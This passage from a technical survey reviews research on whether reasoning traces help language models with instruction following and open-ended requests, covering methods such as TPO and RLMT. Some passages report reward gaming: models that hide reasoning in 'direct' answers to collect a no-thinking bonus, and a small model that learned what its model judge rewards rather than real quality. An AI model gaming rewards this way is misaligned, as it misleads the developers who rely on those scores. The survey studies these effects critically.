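| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 7.6 | 32.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.5 | 28.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with a small reward for marking off the trace | 14.5 | 24.8 |

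With 420 prompts, the standard error of the parent's score is about 1.8 points, so a fall from 16.0% to 7.9% is unlikely to be chance. For the other three parent models, no method lowered the score by more than about two points, which could be chance. Those parents met all constraints on only about 10% of prompts, so their scores had little room to fall.

Compliance also declined as traces got longer. Hard problems tend to produce longer traces and also make mistakes more likely, so this pattern alone is weak evidence that length causes the decline. Fu and colleagues therefore changed the length directly. They inserted the word "Wait" whenever a small DeepSeek-R1 distilled model was about to stop thinking, and the share of individual constraints it met fell steadily. In another experiment, repeating the constraint at the end of the trace raised the share of prompts on which Qwen3-32B met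 all constraints from 43.8% to 59.3%, but lowered its mathematics accuracy from 70.0% to 63.8%.

The benefit of a reminder suggests that a long trace makes a model lose track of the instruction, although the reminder could also help by giving the instruction more emphasis. Li and colleagues, however, found no meaningful correlation between trace length and compliance. The findings may differ because of the tasks, since an IFEval prompt needs far less reasoning than a competition problem.

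The training method also matters. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on one set of mathematics problems in three ways. One version imitated a larger model's traces and answers, another imitated the answers the larger model gave in its direct mode, and a third was trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The base model scored 69.2 on IFEval. The score fell to 42.3 after imitation with traces and to 41.4 after imitation of direct answers, but was 70.0 after reinforcement learning.

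The two imitation results are almost identical, though only one of the models had learned to write traces. The damage therefore seems to come from imitating another model on a narrow range of problems, with or without a trace. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own outputs, and Huan and colleagues found that its word-by-word predictions stayed much closer to the base model's. This may partly explain why the distilled DeepSeek models do badly on chat.

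Huan and colleagues go further and say that the benefits of mathematical reinforcement learning transfer to tasks that need little reasoning. They measure this with a transferability index, the average relative gain on those tasks divided by the average relative gain on mathematics:

$$\text{TI}_{\text{non}}=100\times\frac{\Delta R_{\text{non}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

The index was +29.3 for the model trained by reinforcement learning and −41.2 for the one that imitated traces. But the index is based on relative gains, so it gives most weight to benchmarks where the base model did badly. Nearly nine-tenths of the positive index comes from CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. On IFEval, the test closest to an open-ended request, the gain was 0.8 points. The result therefore shows that reinforcement learning on mathematics need not harm performance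 on such requests, but not that the reasoning carries over to them.

### The same weights with thinking on and off

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) tested five Qwen3 models, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, on IFEval with their built-in thinking mode on and off, keeping the weights and task prompts the same. Turning thinking on reduced the share of prompts on which the model met every constraint, by between 0.55 points for the 14B model and 3.52 points for the smallest. With the same change, three of four Hunyuan models from Tencent gained 1.48 to 3.33 points, and the fourth did not change.

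These averages combine gains on some prompts with losses on others. Thinking switched the result from pass to fail or from fail to pass on 10% to 20% of prompts in the Qwen3 models and 19% to 24% in the Hunyuan models. For Qwen3-8B, 5.2% of prompts went from fail to pass and 6.5% from pass to fail, a net loss of 1.3 points.

Senthil Kumar sorted the constraints into groups. Planning constraints require the model to count or coordinate something across the whole response, such as its length in words, the number of placeholders or the frequency of a letter. Precision constraints require an exact form, such as no commas, all lowercase or a fixed closing phrase, and a single slip violates them. In Qwen3, thinking raised the pass rate on planning constraints by 5.3 points and lowered it on precision constraints by 8.5 points. In the library thread, thinking might help the model fit everything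 into six short tweets but make a stray hashtag more likely.

The split in Qwen3 partly results from the grouping itself, because Senthil Kumar used the direction of the effect to form the groups. Hunyuan is a fairer test because he fixed the groups before looking at its results. All four Hunyuan models gained 10.6 to 20.1 points on planning and lost 5.3 to 9.6 points on precision.

Much of the precision loss comes from longer responses, which give a model more chances to make mistakes. Among pairs of responses with similar lengths, Qwen3's precision loss shrank from 8.5 points to about 2, while its planning gain stayed at around 4. However, this comparison leaves out the prompts where thinking changed the length most, so the pairs are not a random sample.

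Some of the loss may arise before the model writes a trace. Senthil Kumar saved the model's internal activations as it read a prompt in the mode that passed, copied them into the failing mode one component at a time, and had the model write the response again. At least one such patch repaired 52% of the precision failures and 31% of the planning failures. So the mode switch itself seems to change how the model reads an exact-form rule. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the precision failures happened with thinking on and the planning failures with it off.

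Senthil Kumar, like Li and colleagues, found that reasoning led to forbidden commas, stray capitals and extra text after a required ending. But Li and colleagues report that reasoning helps with wrapping a response in quotation marks, whereas Senthil Kumar found that it made Qwen3 worse at this.

### What each comparison measures

A 16-point loss for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a half-point loss for Qwen3-14B do not contradict each other, because the experiments changed different things.

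| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting a model to reason (Li and colleagues) | Weights | Prompt and trace | Does it help to ask this model to reason? |
| Switching a built-in mode (Senthil Kumar) | Weights and task prompt | Mode signal and trace | Should a user turn thinking on in this model? |
| Comparing finished models (Bhaskar and colleagues) | At most the model family | Training data, method and trace | Which model is better? |
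| Training one parent in several ways (Fu and colleagues; Huan and colleagues) | Parent model and source of problems | Training method | What does mathematics training do to a model? |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct's losses here, like its drop on AlpacaEval, partly reflect its lack of practice with reasoning traces. Models with a built-in reasoning mode avoid this problem because their developers trained them to use traces. Comparisons of finished models mix the effect of the trace with other differences in training. Li and colleagues acknowledge this about their own comparison, in which DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.9 points lower than DeepSeek-V3 on IFEval.

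A model with thinking turned off may still reason in its response. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 4,062 tokens per problem on AIME 24 with thinking off, compared with 11,394 with it on. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking Inertia* that 99.9% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's free-form answers contained visible reasoning with thinking disabled. Stricter instructions to give only the answer worked about 40% of the time across five models and lowered their accuracy by about 15 points.

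The figures come from questions with correct answers, so they may not apply to emails or stories. But reasoning in the direct mode can distort a test in either direction. If the direct mode also reasons, the measured benefit of thinking will be too small. If its reasoning appears in a response that was supposed to contain no commas, the direct mode will fail a constraint it might otherwise have met, and the benefit will look too large.

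Researchers also cannot turn reasoning off completely in some commercial models, so they can only compare more reasoning with less. According to *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), the lowest thinking setting for Gemini 3 Flash still allows a little reasoning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro does not offer a setting that low.

### Newer models

Tests of newer models in 2026 mostly cover tasks that are similar to open-ended requests but are not examples of them. *LitVISTA* (2026) tests how well models analyse the structure of literary narratives. GPT-5.1 did much better overall with thinking, though it became less accurate on one part of the task. The thinking versions of Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to do worse than the direct versions, or their results varied from task to task. This is only indirect evidence about creative writing, because a model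 that analyses a story badly might still write a good one.

Thinking seems more useful when instructions conflict. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) gave Qwen models of 12 sizes contradictory instructions and a rule for which should take priority. With thinking on, nine of the 12 followed the rule more often, by up to 26 points. The runs with and without thinking also used different sampling settings, which may have contributed to the gains.

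Thinking helps less with exact manipulation of text. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, Qwen3.6-27B did better without thinking when it had one example to follow. For Gemma 4 31B, thinking made almost no difference on four tasks that the model already did nearly perfectly. This fits the pattern on IFEval, where thinking helps a model weigh several demands but does little to help it produce an exact form. None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, so the size of the effects may have changed.

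### Choosing when to think

If thinking helps with some prompts and harms others, a model could do better by thinking only when it helps. On IFEval, Qwen3-8B passes 73.8% of prompts with thinking always on and 75.1% with it always off. If it used the successful mode for each prompt whenever there was one, it would pass about 80%, which is a rough ceiling for this approach.

Li and colleagues built such a selector by training a separate classifier for each model, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to predict from the instruction whether reasoning would improve compliance. They trained each classifier on half of the data and tested it on the other half. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the classifier raised IFEval accuracy from 59.0% to 69.7%, and nearly all the other models improved too. Having each model select whether to reason worked less well on IFEval, because the models reasoned too often.

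But Li and colleagues measure these gains against a model that always reasons. The natural alternative baseline is a model that never reasons, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 75.2% without reasoning. Of the 13 models with published IFEval scores, ten did better by never reasoning than by following the classifier. On ComplexBench the two policies were about equal. The classifier limited the damage from prompted reasoning, but even with it, most users had little reason to prompt for reasoning.

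A model can also learn during training when to reason. *Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models* (2025) begins with SFT on mathematics, code and science problems with reasoning traces, and on simple factual or conversational requests without them. The model therefore starts out tending to answer conversational requests without a trace, which reinforcement learning can then correct. For each prompt, the model writes several outputs in each mode, and a reward model scores the outputs if the prompt has no definite answer. Training favours the mode with the higher average score, but reasoning must lead by a margin $\delta$ to be preferred over answering directly.

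Suppose two library threads written after a trace score 0.70 and 0.50, averaging 0.60, and two written directly score 0.62 and 0.50, averaging 0.56. Adding a margin of 0.1 to the direct average raises it to 0.66, so the update makes the model more likely to begin a response to this prompt in direct mode. The best thread within each mode receives a separate reward, so the model learns to write better threads as well as to choose a mode.

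This procedure suits open-ended requests because it needs no answer key, but it depends heavily on the reward model. The method's measure of success, hybrid accuracy, is how often the policy picks the mode whose responses a reward model scores higher. If the reward model favors long responses, and thinking produces longer ones, the policy will learn to think too often and still score well on hybrid accuracy.

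Much of the later work remains within mathematics. *When2Think* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) rewards a correct answer and adds a bonus for saving computation. A correct answer without a reasoning trace gets the full bonus. With one, the bonus shrinks as the output gets longer, and faster on problems that a reference model usually solves. On AIME 24, the share of problems solved within three attempts rose from 46% to 56%, while the average output became 28% shorter. But the reward requires a known correct answer, and the tests covered only mathematics and a multiple-choice exam.

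Rewarding direct answers can also train a model to move its reasoning into the answer. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) describes models that do much of their reasoning in the supposedly direct response, and so receive both the reward for a correct answer and the bonus for not thinking. Its remedy is to cap the length of direct responses, with each problem's cap based on the length of the solutions that the model writes after a reasoning trace. An essay or a story has no such natural length, so the cap would be harder to set for open-ended requests.

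Commercial models now routinely choose whether to think before responding. According to Anthropic's *adaptive thinking* documentation, Claude decides for each request whether to think and for how long. An effort setting guides this decision. At the default level Claude almost always thinks, and at the lowest it skips thinking on simple tasks. A comparison of two effort levels on open-ended requests is therefore a comparison of two mixtures of thinking and direct responses. Anthropic reports how many thinking tokens each request used, so a tester can separate the responses that followed a trace from those that did not. Comparing these two groups would not be fair either, because Claude tends to think about the harder requests.

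## Learning to think from preferences between responses

Reasoning learned on mathematics adds little to emails and stories, so the obvious alternative is to train a model to write traces for such requests directly. *Thinking LLMs*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, does this with a method called Thought Preference Optimization (TPO), which needs no answer key or human-written traces. TPO prompts an ordinary chat model to write a trace before each response, then uses preferences between the responses to choose which outputs to make more likely through training.

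### The training loop

The seed model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, does not normally write traces, so the researchers tried two prompts to elicit the first ones. The generic prompt allows the model to write down its thought process before responding and leaves the content open. The specific prompt requires a draft response and an evaluation of that draft. Both specify a phrase or marker that begins the final response, so a simple text search can remove the trace before the user sees the output.

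Each round of training has four steps:

1. Take 5,000 fresh instructions and sample eight outputs for each, every one with its own trace and response.
2. Cut off the traces and have a judge score the responses.
3. For each instruction, find the best and worst responses, and reattach their traces. These two outputs form a preference pair.
4. Train the current model on the pairs with DPO, and begin the next round with the new model.

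The researchers ran up to four rounds and discarded the old pairs each time. For the library thread, the model would write eight plans and eight threads. The judge would read only the threads, but the pair would contain the best and worst threads, each with its plan.

The researchers tried two judges. ArmoRM, a reward model with eight billion parameters, scores each response separately. The Self-Taught Evaluator (STE), with 70 billion parameters, compares two responses and picks the better one. With STE, the method compares every pair in both orders (56 comparisons for eight responses) and converts the results into Elo scores. Some outputs lacked the marker and could not be split. The researchers added these to the training data as rejected examples because the share of such errors was otherwise hard to control.

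DPO trains the trace even though the judge never reads it, because the quantity inside the DPO loss includes the trace's log-probability as well as the response's:

$$\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z^-\mid x)}\right]+\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x,z^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x,z^+)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x,z^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x,z^-)}\right]$$

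The first bracket is for the traces and the second is for the responses. The loss depends only on their sum, so an update gives both the same weight regardless of how much the trace contributed.

### Why the judge reads only the response

*Thinking LLMs* gives several reasons for hiding the trace from the judge. No available judge could evaluate traces, and building one would be difficult because suitable human thoughts are scarce, which also makes imitation difficult. Since the aim is a better response, it may be safer to reward the response directly than to reward the trace, because a higher-scoring trace might not lead to a better response. Hiding the trace also leaves the model free to make mistakes in it, or to write a poor draft and discard it.

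Bhaskar and colleagues later tested the choice to hide the trace from the reward model in their own training method. When their reward model scored the trace and response together, the average over seven benchmarks fell from 42.1 to 36.4, and the Arena-Hard v2 score fell from 15.9 to 9.2. They concluded that the reward model was poorly calibrated for traces. This result supports hiding the trace from a reward model built to score responses, but it is much weaker evidence for hiding it from a judge designed to read traces.

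### Keeping responses from growing

Because of judges' bias towards length, each round of training can make responses longer. In the direct model, average length grew by about 15% in a single round without a correction. TPO therefore adjusts the scores before choosing a pair. Let $s_k$ be the score of response $k$ and $l_k$ its length, and let $N$ normalise each within the group, as GRPO does with rewards. The adjusted score is

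$$s_k \leftarrow N(s_k)-\rho\,N(l_k),$$

where $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose four library threads have scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8 and lengths of 100, 200, 300 and 800 words:

| Length (words) | Score | Normalised score | Normalised length | Adjusted score, $\rho=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | −1.342 | −0.928 | −0.877 |
| 200 | 4 | −0.447 | −0.557 | −0.169 |
| 300 | 6 | 0.447 | −0.186 | 0.540 |
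| 800 | 8 | 1.342 | 1.671 | 0.506 |

With $\rho=0$, the 800-word response is chosen. With $\rho=0.5$, the 300-word response is chosen instead, because it scores 0.540 and the 800-word response scores 0.506. The switch happens at about $\rho=0.48$. The 100-word response is rejected in both cases, so the penalty does not simply favor the shortest response.

The researchers used length penalty values between 0 and 0.5, picking the smallest that kept chosen responses from being longer on average than rejected ones. STE needed a stronger penalty than ArmoRM. The penalty applies only to the response, so the trace can be any length.

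### Results on a small model

This was an early experiment on one small model. Prompting the seed model to think, without training it, lowered its AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 24.9% to 17.3%. After training, the thinking model reached 52.5%, compared with 48.4% for a direct-answer model trained from the same seed with the same judge, instructions and loss. On Arena-Hard, the thinking model scored 37.3% and the direct-answer model 33.0%.

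Most of the improvement came from preference training alone, which raised the direct model by 23.5 points on AlpacaEval and 12.4 on Arena-Hard. Thinking added a further 4.1 and 4.3 points, respectively. The direct model could also reason openly in its response, so the comparison measures what a separate, hidden trace adds.

The headline figures come from the run with the specific prompt and take each model's best round:

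| Round | AlpacaEval, direct | AlpacaEval, thinking | Arena-Hard, direct | Arena-Hard, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 24.9 | 16.4 | 20.6 | 12.4 |
| 1 | 37.6 | 31.0 | 29.9 | 26.6 |
| 2 | 41.1 | 44.9 | 33.0 | 33.2 |
| 3 | 45.2 | 52.5 | 31.7 | 33.7 |
| 4 | 48.4 | 50.8 | 32.2 | 37.3 |

The 52.5% score came from the thinking model in round 3 and the 37.3% from round 4, so no single model achieved both. Thinking was ahead on both benchmarks from round 2 onwards, so choosing the best rounds did not create the lead. But the lead on AlpacaEval was 7.3 points in round 3 and 2.4 in round 4, so the experiment gives only a rough estimate of its size. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of up to 1.8 points.

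The other set-ups are less favourable to thinking. This table again gives the best round for each model, with the thinking model first:

| Judge in training | Instructions | Prompt for the trace | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STE | Synthetic | Generic | 47.6 vs 43.6 | 30.6 vs 33.2 |
| ArmoRM | Synthetic | Generic | 51.1 vs 48.1 | 32.8 vs 31.4 |
| ArmoRM | UltraFeedback | Generic | 50.2 vs 48.4 | 31.8 vs 33.0 |
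| ArmoRM | UltraFeedback | Specific | 52.5 vs 48.4 | 37.3 vs 33.0 |

Thinking scored higher on AlpacaEval in every comparison, but on Arena-Hard in only two of four. In round 4, it led on Arena-Hard only with the specific prompt, and with STE as the judge it trailed by 8.9 points.

Response length may explain part of the disagreement. After the first round on UltraFeedback, a collection of instructions that includes human-written ones, the direct model's responses averaged 2,787 characters, while the thinking models' responses averaged 1,638 with the generic prompt and 1,431 with the specific one. The AlpacaEval figures correct for length but the Arena-Hard figures do not, so a judge's bias toward long responses would help the direct model only on Arena-Hard. By round 4, the specific prompt produced longer responses than the generic one, which would also fit its better Arena-Hard score.

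### Which requests gained

To see where thinking helped, the researchers sorted unseen UltraFeedback instructions into 20 categories of 200 each, and GPT-4 compared the responses of the thinking and direct models. The thinking model did well in research and analysis and in mathematics, as well as in several categories that people rarely associate with reasoning, including marketing, health, and language and translation.

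However, the ranking of the categories is not reliable, because it changed a good deal when the researchers switched to STE as the judge or to the generic prompt. Language and translation, mathematics and reasoning kept their gains across these changes, so the evidence of a gain is stronger for translation than for marketing or health. A similar breakdown of AlpacaEval showed large gains in music and art, entertainment and cooking, but some of those categories contain only a few prompts.

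The thinking model also did better under STE when STE had been the judge in training, as we would expect if training teaches a model its judge's preferences as well as general quality. GPT-4, which was not the training judge, judged the headline results, but it could share biases with the training judge, and the experiment included no blind ranking by human readers. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained against a small reasoning judge scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's o3, but 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Such a small model more likely learned what model judges reward than how to write nearly as well as o3.

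### Shorter traces and worse arithmetic

Traces got shorter during training, although neither the judge nor the length penalty took their length into account. From the seed model to round 4, the average trace fell 61% with the generic prompt, from 815 to 314 characters (about 50 words), and 30% with the specific prompt, from 2,125 to 1,494 characters. For example, when asked for a poem in the style of Pablo Neruda, a model using the generic prompt noted his passionate tone, usual themes and taste for mystery, and then wrote the poem.

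Such traces take little compute. After one round, the generic-prompt model's trace and response together were shorter than the direct model's response alone. Longer traces were not clearly associated with larger gains. Traces were longest for research, art and writing, and among the shortest for language and mathematics, two of the categories with the most consistent gains.

Scores on GSM8K, the set of school word problems, went down. The seed model solved 79.2% when it responded directly. The model trained with the specific prompt solved 70.6%, while the two trained with the generic prompt stayed at about 78%. The drop was much larger when the researchers asked for nothing but the number:

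| Model | Ordinary prompt | Number only |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, before training | 79.2 | 69.7 |
| Direct, after training (synthetic instructions) | 77.6 | 51.3 |
| Thinking, before training | 77.1 | 57.2 |
| Thinking, generic prompt (synthetic instructions) | 78.2 | 21.4 |
| Thinking, generic prompt (UltraFeedback) | 78.5 | 10.2 |
| Thinking, specific prompt (UltraFeedback) | 70.6 | 43.4 |

*Thinking LLMs* attributes the decline to a training set-up unsuited to mathematics, since only 2.2% of the instructions were mathematical and the judge could not check the answers. This is a reasonable explanation for the drop from 79.2% to 70.6%. The collapse in the second column is more puzzling, because a thinking model could calculate in its trace and put only the number in its response. The generic-prompt models seem to have stopped calculating in their traces and relied on working through the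 problem in the response. But the instruction to output only a number may also have discouraged calculation in the trace, so the test does not establish this.

It also seems at odds with the gains in the mathematics category, which were measured by model judges. A judge can rate a clearer or more complete response higher even when its final number is wrong.

### Credit for the trace

A library thread may score well because of the plan in the trace or because of lucky wording in the response. TPO samples only one response per trace, so a single preference pair cannot show which one raised the score.

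Preferences between responses can improve the traces even if some chosen responses come from worse traces, as long as better traces are chosen more often. A trace is better than another if the responses it leads to score higher on average. If scores follow a bell curve and the trace accounts for only a tenth of their variance, with luck and judge error accounting for the rest, then sampling two outputs per instruction would give TPO a chosen output with the better trace about 60% of the time. With the best and worst of eight, the figure rises to about 75%. Over thousands of pairs, training should reinforce useful habits, while the effects of accidental ones should mostly cancel out. If traces have no influence on the score, the figure stays at 50% however many outputs TPO samples, and training changes the traces without improving them.

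The argument applies to whole traces, and a trace can contain both good and bad reasoning. In one GSM8K example, Tara buys eight packs of five canvas bags "for $4 each" and sells every bag for $8. The direct model treats $4 as the price of a pack and gets a profit of $288. The thinking model's trace contains a draft with the same mistake, followed by doubt about the result because a profit nearly ten times the investment seems absurd. Its final response treats $4 as the price of a bag and gets the correct profit of $160. The doubt helped, though the reason for it was poor and the correct calculation appears nowhere in the trace. If a judge preferred this response, training would reinforce the wrong draft along with the doubt.

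More thinking can also make a response worse. When asked for one line of Python that lists the primes up to 200, a specific-prompt model wrote working code in its draft, called it inefficient, and replaced it with code that failed. It then called its own solution terrible and started again, all in the response that the user would see.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment*, argue that scoring only the response gives too coarse a signal. Two responses can score about the same even though the model considered the user's constraints in only one of the reasoning traces. The paper therefore adds a separate reward for the trace, which makes the method more complex than TPO and requires a judge that can tell good reasoning from bad.

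### Replications and successors

The closest thing to a replication is a side experiment by Bhaskar and colleagues, who also re-ran TPO itself and found it weaker than their own method. They trained thinking and direct versions of four models with a single round of DPO. As in TPO, they sampled eight outputs per prompt and scored only the responses. Unlike TPO, they began with supervised fine-tuning, so the thinking models had already practised writing traces. Thinking won on WildBench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v2 for all four models. The table shows its average lead over the three benchmarks, in points:

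| Starting model | Lead after fine-tuning | Lead after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.9 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4.0 | 5.6 |

The benefit of thinking therefore extends beyond a single model or reward model. But much of the lead from thinking existed before any preference training. DPO widened it for the two instruction-tuned models, which resemble TPO's seed model, but not for the two base models.

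Larger models need training too, at least in that generation. When Bhaskar and colleagues prompted Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to plan before responding, its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 42.0 to 21.8 and its WildBench score from 16.3 to −14.5.

*BOLT* (Pang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) took a related approach with models of 7, 8 and 70 billion parameters. It replaced the bare prompt with ten worked examples, had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write long traces in the same style, and fine-tuned the models on the results. According to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), the last stage continued training with a reward model that favours good final answers. Scores rose on Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and WildBench, so the approach seems to work at larger sizes. It is unclear how much of the rise comes from the traces, since TPO's direct model also improved greatly without them.

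The best kind of trace may depend on model size. *ThinkPatterns-21k* (2025) tested models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Models below 30 billion parameters benefited from most forms of structured thinking, while the 32-billion-parameter models did better with unstructured thinking. The advantage of asking for a draft and an evaluation, which TPO showed at eight billion parameters, may therefore disappear in larger models.

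## Reinforcement learning with a reward model that sees only the response

TPO, the method in *Thinking LLMs*, learns from the best and worst of eight outputs and draws new samples only once per round. Reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking (RLMT), Bhaskar and colleagues' method, also hides the trace from the grader, but it updates the model after every small batch and learns from all eight outputs. The researchers tested RLMT on four models with three training algorithms and compared each run with a direct model, so their results are much better evidence about the value of the trace than TPO's.

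### The objective and the recipe

RLMT maximises the expected score of the response over sampled traces and responses:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{(z,y)\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\;r(x,y)$$

The reward $r$ comes from RLHF, so the prompts need no answer key, and the trace $z$ comes from RLVR.

The same objective can be written in terms of the value of a trace:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,V(x,z),\qquad V(x,z)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,z)}\,r(x,y)$$

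$V$ is the average score of the responses the model writes after a particular trace. Suppose the library threads average 0.7 after one plan and 0.5 after another. If the model uses each plan half the time, its expected score is 0.6. If it learns to use the better plan 75% of the time, its expected score rises to 0.65, even if it writes tweets no better from either plan. Training can also raise $V$ by teaching the model to write better tweets from a given plan.

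The main recipe has four steps:

1. Take about 6,000 prompts from Tülu 3, an open collection of training data, and have Gemini 2.5 Flash write a trace and a response for each. Gemini's own reasoning is not accessible, so these are simulated traces, which Gemini writes because the prompt asks for a detailed plan first.
2. Fine-tune the model on these examples for two passes. This is the warm start.
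3. Take about 7,500 other prompts, which real users sent to a chatbot, and sample eight outputs for each. Cut off the traces and score the responses with Skywork, a reward model with eight billion parameters.
4. Update the model with GRPO, using 64 prompts per step for 120 steps, or about one pass through the prompts.

The whole reinforcement-learning run uses about 61,000 outputs. The "zero" variant skips the first two steps and starts from a base model. Each prompt begins with a fixed instruction to write a plan and then a response.

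### Matched results on chat

The table gives the average score on WildBench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v2 after GRPO, and the thinking model's lead before reinforcement learning. For the zero runs, this is the lead of the untrained base model with a thinking prompt.

| Starting model | Lead before RL | Direct, after RL | Thinking, after RL | Lead after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 3.3 |
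| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.9 | 31.0 | 34.7 | 3.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.9 | 35.8 | 44.0 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4.0 | 31.8 | 39.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, zero | −0.3 | 9.8 | 15.6 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, zero | −1.0 | 23.5 | 29.0 | 5.5 |

Thinking outperformed not thinking in all six comparisons. As with DPO, training widened the lead for the two instruction-tuned models but not for the two warm-started base models. The lead also grew in both zero runs.

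The zero runs are the cleanest test because, unlike the warm-start runs, they use no responses that Gemini wrote after a plan. Thinking also starts at a slight disadvantage in these runs, yet it ends more than five points ahead.

Preference training still improved scores more than thinking did. GRPO raised the direct version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 18.5 to 35.8, a gain of 17.3 points. Thinking added an average of 8.2 points, with leads of 13.1 on AlpacaEval 2, 8.4 on WildBench and 3.0 on Arena-Hard v2.

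The size of the lead also depends on the algorithm. With PPO, the thinking version led the direct version by 5.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 5.7 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the two versions of the Llama base model tied at 25.2. The direct version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 37.4 with PPO, higher than with GRPO, so comparing the best thinking version with the best direct version reduces the lead for this model from 8.2 to 6.6 points. The algorithm matters far more without a warm start. The Qwen base model with thinking reached 29.0 with GRPO but −19.4 with PPO, barely above its starting score.

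Bhaskar and colleagues also compare their best model with much larger ones. Across the three chat benchmarks and creative writing, the thinking version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averages 54.1, ahead of GPT-4o at 53.2 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct at 45.2. The version that answers directly averages 47.8, which also beats the Qwen model, though that model is nine times its size. Much of this success comes from training on preferences, which these benchmarks also measure.

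The same caution applies to the zero runs. On chat, the Llama base model scored 15.6 after training on about 7,500 prompts, while Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained in several stages on more than 25 million examples, scored 10.1. But across all seven benchmarks, which include factual knowledge and precise instructions, Meta's model scored higher, 30.8 to 28.7.

### What human readers preferred

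To check the model judges, the researchers ranked responses to 50 random WildBench prompts without knowing which model had written them. The responses came from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and from the thinking and direct versions of the Llama base model, both trained with a warm start followed by GRPO.

| Model | Mean reciprocal rank | Wins against the thinking model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, thinking | 0.72 | – |
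| Llama-3.1-8B, direct | 0.55 | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 0.57 | 40% |

The thinking model won 31 of its 50 comparisons with the direct model (62%). If readers had no preference, a result at least this lopsided in either direction would occur about 12% of the time. The ranking supports the automatic scores but would not establish a benefit on its own.

Length is unlikely to explain the preference for thinking over direct responses, since the researchers noticed no significant difference in length between the two. But brevity probably hurt the 70-billion-parameter model, which tended to give very short answers, such as a list of places to visit with a few words on each. Readers liked the short answers for some mathematics problems but not overall.

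One model in this test led the other by only 3.3 points on the automatic chat benchmarks. The larger lead for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was not checked with a human ranking.

### Where thinking did not help

Outside chat, the results are mixed. Each cell in this table gives the direct model's score, then the thinking model's, after a warm start and GRPO. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of the MMLU exam.

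| Starting model | Creative Writing v3 | MMLU-Redux | IFEval | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.2 / 80.9 | 61.2 / 61.7 | 36.8 / 36.4 | 18.8 / 19.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9 / 65.7 | 72.8 / 67.3 | 38.4 / 46.8 | 65.0 / 64.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 83.6 / 84.3 | 71.7 / 70.0 | 61.2 / 57.1 | 50.6 / 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.6 / 75.6 | 73.1 / 71.5 | 63.0 / 60.1 | 65.8 / 65.0 |

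Thinking lowered the Llama base model's creative-writing score by 3.3 points but raised the scores of the other three models. The loss does not seem to be a stable effect of thinking. With PPO, the same base model scored 81.9 on creative writing when trained to think and 71.3 when trained to answer directly. Switching the warm-start data also turned the loss into a small gain.

Factual knowledge suffered more consistently. Three of the four thinking models scored lower than their direct counterparts on MMLU-Redux, and the Qwen base model lost 5.5 points. But thinking helped three of the four models on PopQA, which asks about both famous and obscure subjects, and the Llama base model rose from 24.5 to 30.3. Bhaskar and colleagues did not expect reinforcement learning to teach new facts. They aimed only to avoid a decline, and did not always succeed.

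The researchers blame the reward model for the drop in IFEval scores, which has little to do with the thinking trace. Both the thinking and direct versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct finished at least 14 points below the original model. The Llama base model scored 50.5 after a direct warm start and 56.0 after a thinking one, but both fell to about 36 after reinforcement learning. If the reward model cannot tell whether a response follows the rules in the prompt, a model gets no extra reward for listing those rules in its plan.

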